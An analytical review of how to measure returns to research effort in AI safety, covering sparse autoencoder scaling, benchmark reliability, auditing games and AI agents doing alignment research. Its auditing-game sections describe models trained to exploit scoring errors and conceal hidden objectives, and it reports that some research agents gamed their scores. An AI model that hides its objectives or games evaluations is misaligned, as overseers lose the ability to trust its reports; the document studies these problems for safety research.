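Feature absorption shows how extra latents can do harm. A latent might respond to words beginning with S, except for an arbitrary 5% of them, because narrower latents respond to those words instead. Training rewards this because fewer latents are active at once. But a researcher who switched off the "starts with S" latent would wrongly believe they had removed the concept.

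In the test of spurious correlations, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using examples in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researchers then switch off the 20 latents most closely connected with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Wider SAEs tended to do worse. One possible reason is that 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a wider SAE, but for most designs, wider SAEs still did worse when the researchers varied the number of latents they switched off.

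Insufficient training may also have contributed. The team trained all of its own SAEs, which had between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, on the same 500 million tokens. If the GPT-2 rule from Gao and colleagues applies here, an SAE 16 times as wide needs about five times as many tokens to finish training. Karvonen and colleagues found that their SAEs with 16,000 latents had achieved most of their scores after a tenth of the training, which makes insufficient training a less likely explanation. However, they warn that wider SAEs may need longer.

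### What a larger dictionary adds

Anthropic's 2024 warning about the compute needed to find every concept in Claude 3 Sonnet depends on the assumption that there is a full set to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, each twice as wide as the one before.

Increasing the number of latents from 768 to 98,304 reduced reconstruction error by 58%. The first doubling reduced it by 18% and the last by 6%. To see where the improvement came from, the researchers added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the added latent contained information the smaller SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the smaller SAE already had something similar, so the same information was counted twice.

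Wider SAEs contained some latents that closely matched those in smaller SAEs and others that captured features the smaller ones missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE reconstructed text containing that phrase noticeably worse than other text.

Other latents were combinations of latents the smaller SAE already had. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one. Because training rewards using fewer latents at a time, it favours the nine combinations, although they add no information.

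The team found such combinations in practice by training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. The second SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. In a test on a random sample of latents, a language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

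Counting latents overstates what added compute achieves, because an unknown share of them are combinations of other features. No width produces the correct list of features, so Leask and colleagues advise choosing a width to suit the task. They studied only two small models and no very large SAEs, so the share of new information could be higher in a model like Claude 3 Sonnet.

Comparisons with random models raise a different doubt. If an SAE finds "interpretable" latents in an untrained network, interpretability scores partly reflect the text and the scoring method. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on Pythia-1B, a small open model, and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs on the trained model were much better at detecting known concepts and removing spurious correlations, but they scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability.

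Automated interpretability was one of the two measures that improved with width in Gemma Scope. But its scores barely separate a trained model from a random one, so the improvement is weak evidence that anyone learned more about the model from the extra compute. Reconstruction does not have quite the same problem, but it is the proxy that these tests were meant to check.

In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. In its tests, simple probes had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team knew the method well and had plenty of compute, but judged that the returns to its time would be higher elsewhere.

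Yet Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, citing a surge of work that used SAEs to trace how models carry out complex behaviour. The two decisions are compatible if the team thought that improving SAEs was a poor use of researchers' time but that supplying them to others was still a good use of compute. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-authored both the probing study that criticised SAEs and the Gemma Scope 2 paper.

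### The case for continuing to scale

SAEBench also contains the best argument for the method. A design called Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls, learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time instead of letting the narrow ones break up the broad ones. In the team's own SAEs, it reconstructed activations slightly less well than the leading alternatives but was clearly better at separating concepts, and its lead grew with width. On removing spurious correlations, most older designs got worse as they grew, while Matryoshka generally improved. (The oldest design also improved in one comparison, but from the lowest scores of all.)

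The return to extra width on this test was negative for most of the older designs but positive for Matryoshka. This complicates any estimate of *b*. Because a new design changed the return to compute, a scaling study of one design cannot show whether an agenda as a whole is short of compute. Anyone who judged by reconstruction error alone would have rejected Matryoshka. Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2 and says it fixes certain flaws in the original Gemma Scope.

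Matryoshka SAEs still showed slightly more absorption as they grew, and their advantage on spurious correlations did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model may not represent the relevant concepts well enough for the test to work.

Defenders of SAEs can also object that probing is the wrong task to judge them by. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Because an SAE needs no labels, it could reveal a concept nobody had thought to check for, which matters if the worry is that a model has learned something its developers did not intend. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may be useful for other tasks, and cite earlier studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier and exposed unwanted features in a model trained on human preferences.

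They also tried discovery themselves, using SAEs to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns in their datasets. The SAEs found problems, but simple methods found them too once the team looked for suitable ones. It is unclear whether anyone would have looked for those methods without the SAE results. Auditing games, in which researchers search a model for a behaviour that someone has hidden in it, test discovery more directly.

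### The return to neurons

Late-2026 work on individual neurons bears on whether this compute was put to good use. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, and warns that the new figure depends on what counts as a single job.

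He attributes this to neurons growing outwards from one concept to related ones. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result could mistake it for an arbitrary mixture.

In SAEBench, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues had found that Gemma Scope latents scored much higher on automated interpretability than the neurons of the same models. The results may disagree because the test uses only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron adds to the output. In one model that Shone and Dunlap studied, for example, a single neuron promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its inputs look unrelated even though its contribution to the output is the same.

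Neurons can be easy to describe without being useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful neurons are in practice, with no additional training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models.

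As in the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, an ordinary classifier does best at detection when labels are available. Using neurons takes less compute than using SAEs because it requires no trained dictionary. If neurons do as well as SAEs on the tasks that matter, the compute spent on training dictionaries had a low return compared with using neurons, which were already available.

That conclusion has two limits. First, neurons of this kind exist only in a model's MLP layers. Many SAEs, including the one that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, instead take as input the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), which has no neurons. Second, some of the case for neurons relies on trained SAEs, because Arora and colleagues showed that neurons were good enough by comparing them with SAEs on sparsity.

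Studying neurons also takes compute. Cammarata wants to run experiments "at agentic scale", and the technical companion to his essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses AI agents to write and test descriptions of neurons. Some of the compute that once trained dictionaries would then run agents that do research.

How much compute it would take depends on how the number of relevant neurons grows. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a Qwen model for each token, the loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai points out that these sparsity figures come from a single model. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token to keep the increase in loss the same rose twentyfold, even though the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

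## Measuring progress when the quality of research is disputed

Every estimate of returns compares a change in output with a change in inputs, so an error in measuring output carries into the estimate. The estimate based on conference counts gave an elasticity of about four because it used papers as the measure of progress. Whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked like a good use of compute depended on what people scored. More data can make an estimate from a noisy measure more precise, but it can't correct an estimate whose measure tracks the wrong thing.

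### Peer review

The obvious first way to adjust for quality is to count only papers that pass peer review. The NeurIPS conference has twice tested how consistent its acceptance decisions are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). In 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions, they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

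Some of these papers were borderline, and counting near misses as agreement lowers the 2021 figure to 16.0%. Stricter selection does not improve agreement. If the conference had taken only the papers recommended for talks or spotlights, the two committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three.

This much noise matters for a small agenda. Suppose an agenda gets 20 papers accepted out of 88 submissions, roughly the 2021 rate. At the 2021 disagreement rate, luck alone would typically change that total by about three papers in either direction, and the difference between two such years by about 4.5. The imaginary agenda's increase from 20 results to 24 when its staff doubled could therefore have been due to chance.

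Cortes and Lawrence, the chairs who ran the 2014 experiment, estimated in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that half the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share, even after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations seven years later was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at picking out the best ones. Accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which would weaken the correlation in any case.

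Cortes and Lawrence also warn that consistent decisions can still be wrong. Two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. Reviewers for a machine-learning conference could agree that an alignment paper is sound and novel without judging whether it makes AI safer.

### Citations

Citations show how much other researchers use a paper, but in a fast-growing field they also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose every interpretability preprint cites the same number of papers from each of the two previous years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 69 interpretability preprints in 2021 and 206 in the following two years, or 3.0 later preprints for each one from 2021. It counts 125 in 2023 and 914 in the following two years, or 7.3 for each one from 2023. The average 2023 preprint would therefore collect about 2.4 times as many citations as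 the average 2021 preprint without being any better.

Citation rates differ by field and year, so analysts usually divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. That allows a fair comparison of two papers from 2023, but the corrected figure averages one in every year, so it cannot show whether the field as a whole became more productive.

Citation counts give critical and favorable citations equal weight. For example, papers showing that sparse autoencoders underperform add to the citation totals of the papers that introduced the method.

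### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

A benchmark should do better, because it scores the product of the research. SAEBench is the standard benchmark for SAEs. In May 2026, Chanin, one of its co-authors, published an audit of it titled *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE from Gemma Scope, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores was noise.

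Take the test of spurious correlation removal. At its usual setting, which switches off ten latents, the average score was 0.174 and the standard deviation, *s*, was 0.008. If a researcher scores two SAEs once each, the smallest gap that passes a 95% test is

minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93 × *s*

The 2.776 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*. Here the minimum gap is 0.031. If a new design scores 0.195 and the old one 0.174, the gap of 0.021 is too small to trust, even though it is a 12% improvement. Scoring each SAE five times would lower the minimum to about 0.012 by the same formula, and the gap would then be large enough to trust.

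Noise of this kind can make extra staff look productive when they are not. Suppose a team trains ten SAEs of identical quality, scores each once and reports the highest score. On average, that score will be about 0.012 too high. If the team doubles its staff and trains 20 SAEs, the reported score will be about 0.015 too high, so the larger team will appear to have made progress.

Some of the measures have a worse problem than noise, because they don't reliably track how good an SAE is. When the tests switched off 500 latents, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as the SAEs trained. At the usual setting of ten latents, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, which makes it possible to calculate an SAE's true quality. A perfect SAE scored lower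 on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and targeted probe perturbation scores had no correlation with true quality at the usual setting.

Two of the results that made wider SAEs look worse relied on these measures, and so did part of the case for the Matryoshka design. That evidence is now weaker than it seemed in 2025.

To see whether the benchmark could separate similar SAEs, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants beyond what chance would produce. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, whose relevance is disputed. Two come from a probing test with 113 tasks, and the last checks whether editing one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, leaves its other attributes unchanged. On nine of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three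 training runs.

The audit ran this test on only one small language model, with only three runs per variant. The measures agreed with one another more when the SAEs were very different (an average rank correlation of 0.44) than when they were similar (0.08). SAEBench can therefore probably detect a major new design, but it will miss most of the small improvements that added researchers are likely to make. Anyone relying on it would tend to conclude that the agenda was limited by ideas.

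### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A different problem with benchmarks for the safety of whole models is that they may measure only how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one number per model, then correlated that number with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

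| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used in scalable oversight experiments | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Used in scalable oversight experiments | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% | 34.2% |
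| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. The same confusion would distort an estimate of returns. Companies trained larger models in the same years that they hired more safety researchers, so measuring output by TruthfulQA would credit the researchers with improvements that came from extra training compute. Measuring it by the paper's sycophancy test would blame them for worse scores that also came from the added compute.

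Ren and colleagues are less convincing when they conclude that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving capability. Researchers use questions from QuALITY and GPQA in oversight experiments, but they are trying to improve scores such as the performance gap recovered (PGR), not a model's raw score on those benchmarks. PGR compares methods on the same pair of models, which removes much of the effect of capability.

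Holding the model constant helps with other measures too. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, which grades a model's stated confidence, closely tracked accuracy across different models (a 95.5% correlation). They thought it could still isolate good calibration when comparing methods on one model.

Safety benchmarks can also disagree with each other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that were unreliable or too easy to distinguish between the models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the scoring format was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the concept they were meant to measure. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept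 like bias may have several dimensions, so disagreement does not prove that either benchmark is bad. Still, two funders who chose different bias benchmarks could draw opposite conclusions about the same year's research.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreement among tests for AI agents. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Among the first seven models, those that correctly cleared more harmless records tended to refuse fewer harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

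### Independent checking

Another way to measure output is to count only results that others have verified. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a July 2026 pilot study that looked for signs of such checks in papers. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Nine discussed the limits of their results, and one met the study's standard for transparency.

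Navaie coded the pilot's ten papers alone. Two were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings, and scalable oversight was not sampled. The 95% interval for the share of papers with independent checks runs from 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie argues that such checks would not be common even at the upper end. But the study counted only checks that a paper itself cites, and outsiders usually replicate a result after it is published. A larger study, of at least 30 papers with two coders, is under way.

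If the true rate of checking is close to zero, verified results are too rare to estimate an elasticity from. Raising the rate would take researchers away from new work, so a field that checked more would produce fewer papers but might make more progress. Publishing full data would make checking easier. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of models with planted quirks, reran an earlier team's interpretability tests and notes that the team had published its results as figures, without full tables.

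### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether a tool helps players find a flaw that another group has trained into a model.

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team could only query the model. Because it lacked the training data as well as the internals, its failure does not show how much interpretability contributed to the other teams' success.

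Games with human players are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot play again, whereas AI agents can start afresh each time. In 2025 Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, then built 56 target models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each examination and succeeded if any of them was right.

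| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Putting opening words in the target's mouth, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The difference between the success rates with and without a tool directly measures what the tool adds. For interpretability tools, whether they helped or hurt depended on how the team had trained the target models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little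 overall, though on one model sceptical of AI regulation they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, compared with 15 for two of the prompting tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes ignored the tool, followed false leads, or drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence. *How to train your model organism* scores a tool's output directly, by having a language model judge how relevant the output is to the true quirk. Scoring tools this way may therefore overstate how useful they are.

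The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better investigator might have got more from the same tools. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested a stronger agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on a different task. The agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit to it, and had to predict whether the edit would change a model's behaviour. Nobody had planted the behaviours studied. In one case, a model misread what a short function returned because its parameters were called "max" and "min", and the error nearly vanished when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Three interpretability tools, including SAEs, still did not improve the agent's predictions for either of the two models tested, and replacing Claude with agents from two other companies made no difference.

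The tools' output often described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly included the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Auditing games may therefore overstate how much interpretability helps in practice, since narrow training on a planted flaw can leave traces that natural behaviour does not.

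Public games also run mostly on open models that lag behind the frontier, so the results may not carry over to the models people most want to audit. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found a similar, growing lag in academic evaluations of language models in fields such as medicine and law.

### What interpretability has achieved

Expert judgement could in principle take account of all this, but experts disagree about what interpretability is for. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. He reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably dead.

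Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, is more critical. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that years of effort had brought little insight into how AI systems behave. They blamed the assumption that a complex system can be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow, and recommended studying higher-level patterns first. If they are right, adding researchers or compute to the mechanistic approach would bring poor returns.

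Nanda wants to keep the agenda and change how researchers judge it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety problem. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and to develop new ones only when those fail. It still supports curiosity-driven work, provided the work has a time limit and is validated on a proxy task at the end. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented this approach as a way to make progress on safety problems that researchers can test on today's models.

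Defenders of the ambitious programme think such tests select for the wrong research. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have foreseen the effects of theories they had not yet invented. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability has extra overhead that competing black-box methods avoid. If only work that outperforms those methods continues, researchers may abandon work that increases understanding.

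The Newton argument is weak because it is so hard to refute that it could have been used to defend alchemy as well as mechanics. The point about costs is stronger, because a method that is too expensive to compete today can still reveal something that no amount of prompting would. But the method's supporters then need another way to show that they have understood something.

The table shows how each side would probably score some of the same results, judging by these arguments.

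| Result | Hendrycks | Nanda | Defender of the ambitious programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic extracts millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Little progress: a long list that does not explain behaviour | Promising, but unproven until the latents help with a task | Major progress: a first detailed look inside a commercial model |
| SAE probes fail to beat ordinary classifiers (2025) | Confirms that the approach is misguided | Useful: shows researchers where not to spend their time | Minor: tests only concepts that people already know |
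| Three of four teams find a hidden objective (2025) | Weak evidence: other methods may explain it | Strong progress: a realistic task with a clear result | Encouraging, but finding a flaw is not understanding the model |
| The estimated share of interpretable neurons rises from 1.7% to about 90% (2023–2026) | Little progress unless it explains behaviour at a higher level | Promising, but needs comparison with simple methods | Major progress towards reading the whole network |

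Disagreement like this can change the conclusion about what limits an agenda, even when both sides read the data correctly. Suppose an agenda doubles its staff, and the number of papers describing a new mechanism rises from 8 a year to 16, while the number beating a simple baseline stays at 2. A defender of the ambitious programme who counts the first kind gets an elasticity of one and concludes that the agenda is labour-limited. A pragmatist who counts the second kind gets an elasticity of zero and may conclude that the agenda needs a new idea.

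### Measures that both sides could accept in advance

Predicting how a model will behave after a change is probably the best test of progress. Someone who claims to understand a mechanism should be able to say what will happen when the input changes. The test is fair to the ambitious programme because it doesn't require the knowledge to be useful yet, and it gives pragmatists a result they can check. The version by Karvonen and colleagues tests explanations of behaviour rather than of internal computation, so defenders of the programme may want to add predictions about what happens when researchers alter particular neurons or latents.

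Auditing games could also measure progress if the targets are hard enough. On the most difficult models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Black-box methods fail on these models too, so nobody could dismiss a large gain from interpretability by arguing that a simpler method would have worked. Keeping the target models and the investigator fixed would also stop general improvements in AI from counting as progress in interpretability.

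Both sides would have to settle the details before seeing any results:

- which simple methods serve as the baseline, and what each side may spend
- who plants the flaws, and how many targets have behaviour that nobody planted
- how large a gain must be to count, given the noise between repeated runs
- the date by which a lack of progress counts against the programme

The date for judging the programme would be the hardest thing to agree on. Pragmatists want results on current models, while a defender who compares the field to physics before Newton could ask for decades. A compromise would be to score predictions every year and judge practical usefulness later. Funders could then compare each year's scores with staff and compute, even if the two sides still disagreed about the programme's ultimate worth.

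## Experiments that add AI agents as researchers

Experiments with AI agents can come close to a controlled test of what added research effort achieves. The experimenter chooses the problem and the scoring method before the work starts, then records how the score changes as the agents' hours and training runs add up. Unlike people in a growing field, the agents do not drift towards fashionable topics. The experimenter can also repeat the experiment with fresh agents and change one condition.

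Anthropic published two such studies in 2026. In both, more agent-hours also meant more training runs, so the results measure only the combined return to labour and experimental compute. This is their main weakness as evidence on which of the two is the bottleneck. Separating their effects would take an experiment that varies each independently, like the one Cunningham and colleagues propose.

### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

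In April 2026, Wen and colleagues set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision. The strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, and the weak teacher was a chat model one-eighth its size. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people preferred, using only the teacher's unreliable labels.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then started from code for the same methods. They proposed ideas, trained models, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and a combined 800 hours, the agents had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000 for model use and computing.

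If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its later study, that time would cost $16,800. So for roughly the same money, the agents closed almost the whole gap and the two researchers closed less than a quarter of it.

However, the comparison favors the agents. The people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the people's code. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so their final score is the best of many attempts on the same test.

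The variety of successful methods is better evidence about the bottleneck than the top score. Wen and colleagues describe five in detail, with PGRs of 0.62, 0.68, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.93, which work in different ways. One trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about and adds the rest later. Another keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the text. Some came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

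There were several workable ideas that nobody had found time to try, as one would expect if the problem was limited by labour. If it had needed one rare insight, one method would probably have succeeded while the others stayed near 0.2.

The gains carried over only partly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse.

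Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, within the noise. The method was not the agents' best, having scored 0.78 in the original experiment, and the team suspects that it elicited the model's preferences too crudely. Another method might still succeed, but a large gain on two small models is poor evidence of a similar gain on a commercial model.

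### Five agents for each of ten failures

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a data-centre chip. The models they were trying to fix had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the agents could not train them on answers from a stronger model.

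Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap closed, as with PGR, but here the gap was between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. If it closed none of the gap on one benchmark, it would score zero, so a method could not score well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

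The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always made the original models safer in Petri, an automated audit that generates new conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

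The study rejected methods that significantly reduced performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions, but its check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points, according to the longer blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Some of the measured safety gain may therefore have come from making the models less useful.

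Some agents in both studies gamed the score, and the researchers excluded the cases they caught.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The team then implemented each idea and trained the model three times with different random seeds.

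After an average of 6.4 hours of search, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. For three of them, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The agents' advantage on deception depends heavily on whether their best methods are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method in each run closed 85% of the gap, averaged across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on the run and on whether "20%" means percentage points.

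The best human idea for deception and the agents' winning method were also the same at their core. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents added pairs of prompts that were identical except for whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything. At least one person found the main idea within a working day but had no chance to test and revise it.

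Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. They also note that researchers at the leading companies might have had more time and stronger incentives to develop something better.

To test whether human guidance helped, the team launched 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas, and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups got similar scores.

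This suggests that starting ideas were not scarce for these problems. But both groups had access to the same survey of published research, nearly all of which presumably came from people. The experiment shows that one more human idea added little to a large existing supply, which is evidence about the marginal return to human ideas, not their total value.

### Why parallel search flattens

Suppose agents work on a problem with a fixed score, and only their best idea matters. If the quality of each idea is an independent draw from a normal distribution, adding agents raises the expected quality of the best idea slowly.

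| Ideas tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Average gain per added idea since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | – |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |

Going from 10 ideas to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7. A research agenda can therefore gain a lot from its first hundred attempts and very little from the next hundred, even if the agents never duplicate work and always have enough chips.

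At that stage, raising the average quality of the ideas helps much more than adding attempts. If a new insight improved every idea by one standard deviation, the expected best result from ten attempts would be 2.5, the same as from 100 attempts without the insight. Parallel search can therefore make an agenda idea-limited by using up the gains available from more attempts.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the agents beat the people. People proposed about four ideas for each failure. The expected best of four draws is about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 150 is about 2.6 above it. If both groups' ideas were equally varied, the agents' best idea would on average still win even if their average idea was 1.5 standard deviations worse.

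The best result keeps growing faster than the table shows if a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, and grows more slowly if the ideas resemble each other. Agents also learn from earlier results, which makes later ideas better than independent draws would be.

Even so, the results roughly match the table. Chen and colleagues found that, in an average run, the score had reached about 80% of its final value a quarter of the way through. For 150 independent draws, the expected best after the first quarter is also about 80% of the expected best after all 150. The match is partly luck, because the score is measured relative to the untrained model and the calculation relative to an average idea.

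Noise also inflates the winning score, as it does when a team reports the best of several SAEs. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise in a score and *t* the standard deviation of the methods' true quality. If both are normally distributed, the winner of 150 is expected to look too good by

overstatement ≈ 2.6 × *s*² ÷ √(*s*² + *t*²)

With a noise level of 5 points and a true spread of 10, luck inflates the best method's score by about 6 points. If the methods were all equally good, the inflation would be 13 points. The unseen benchmark and the Petri audits guard against this, since a lucky score on one test is unlikely to repeat on another.

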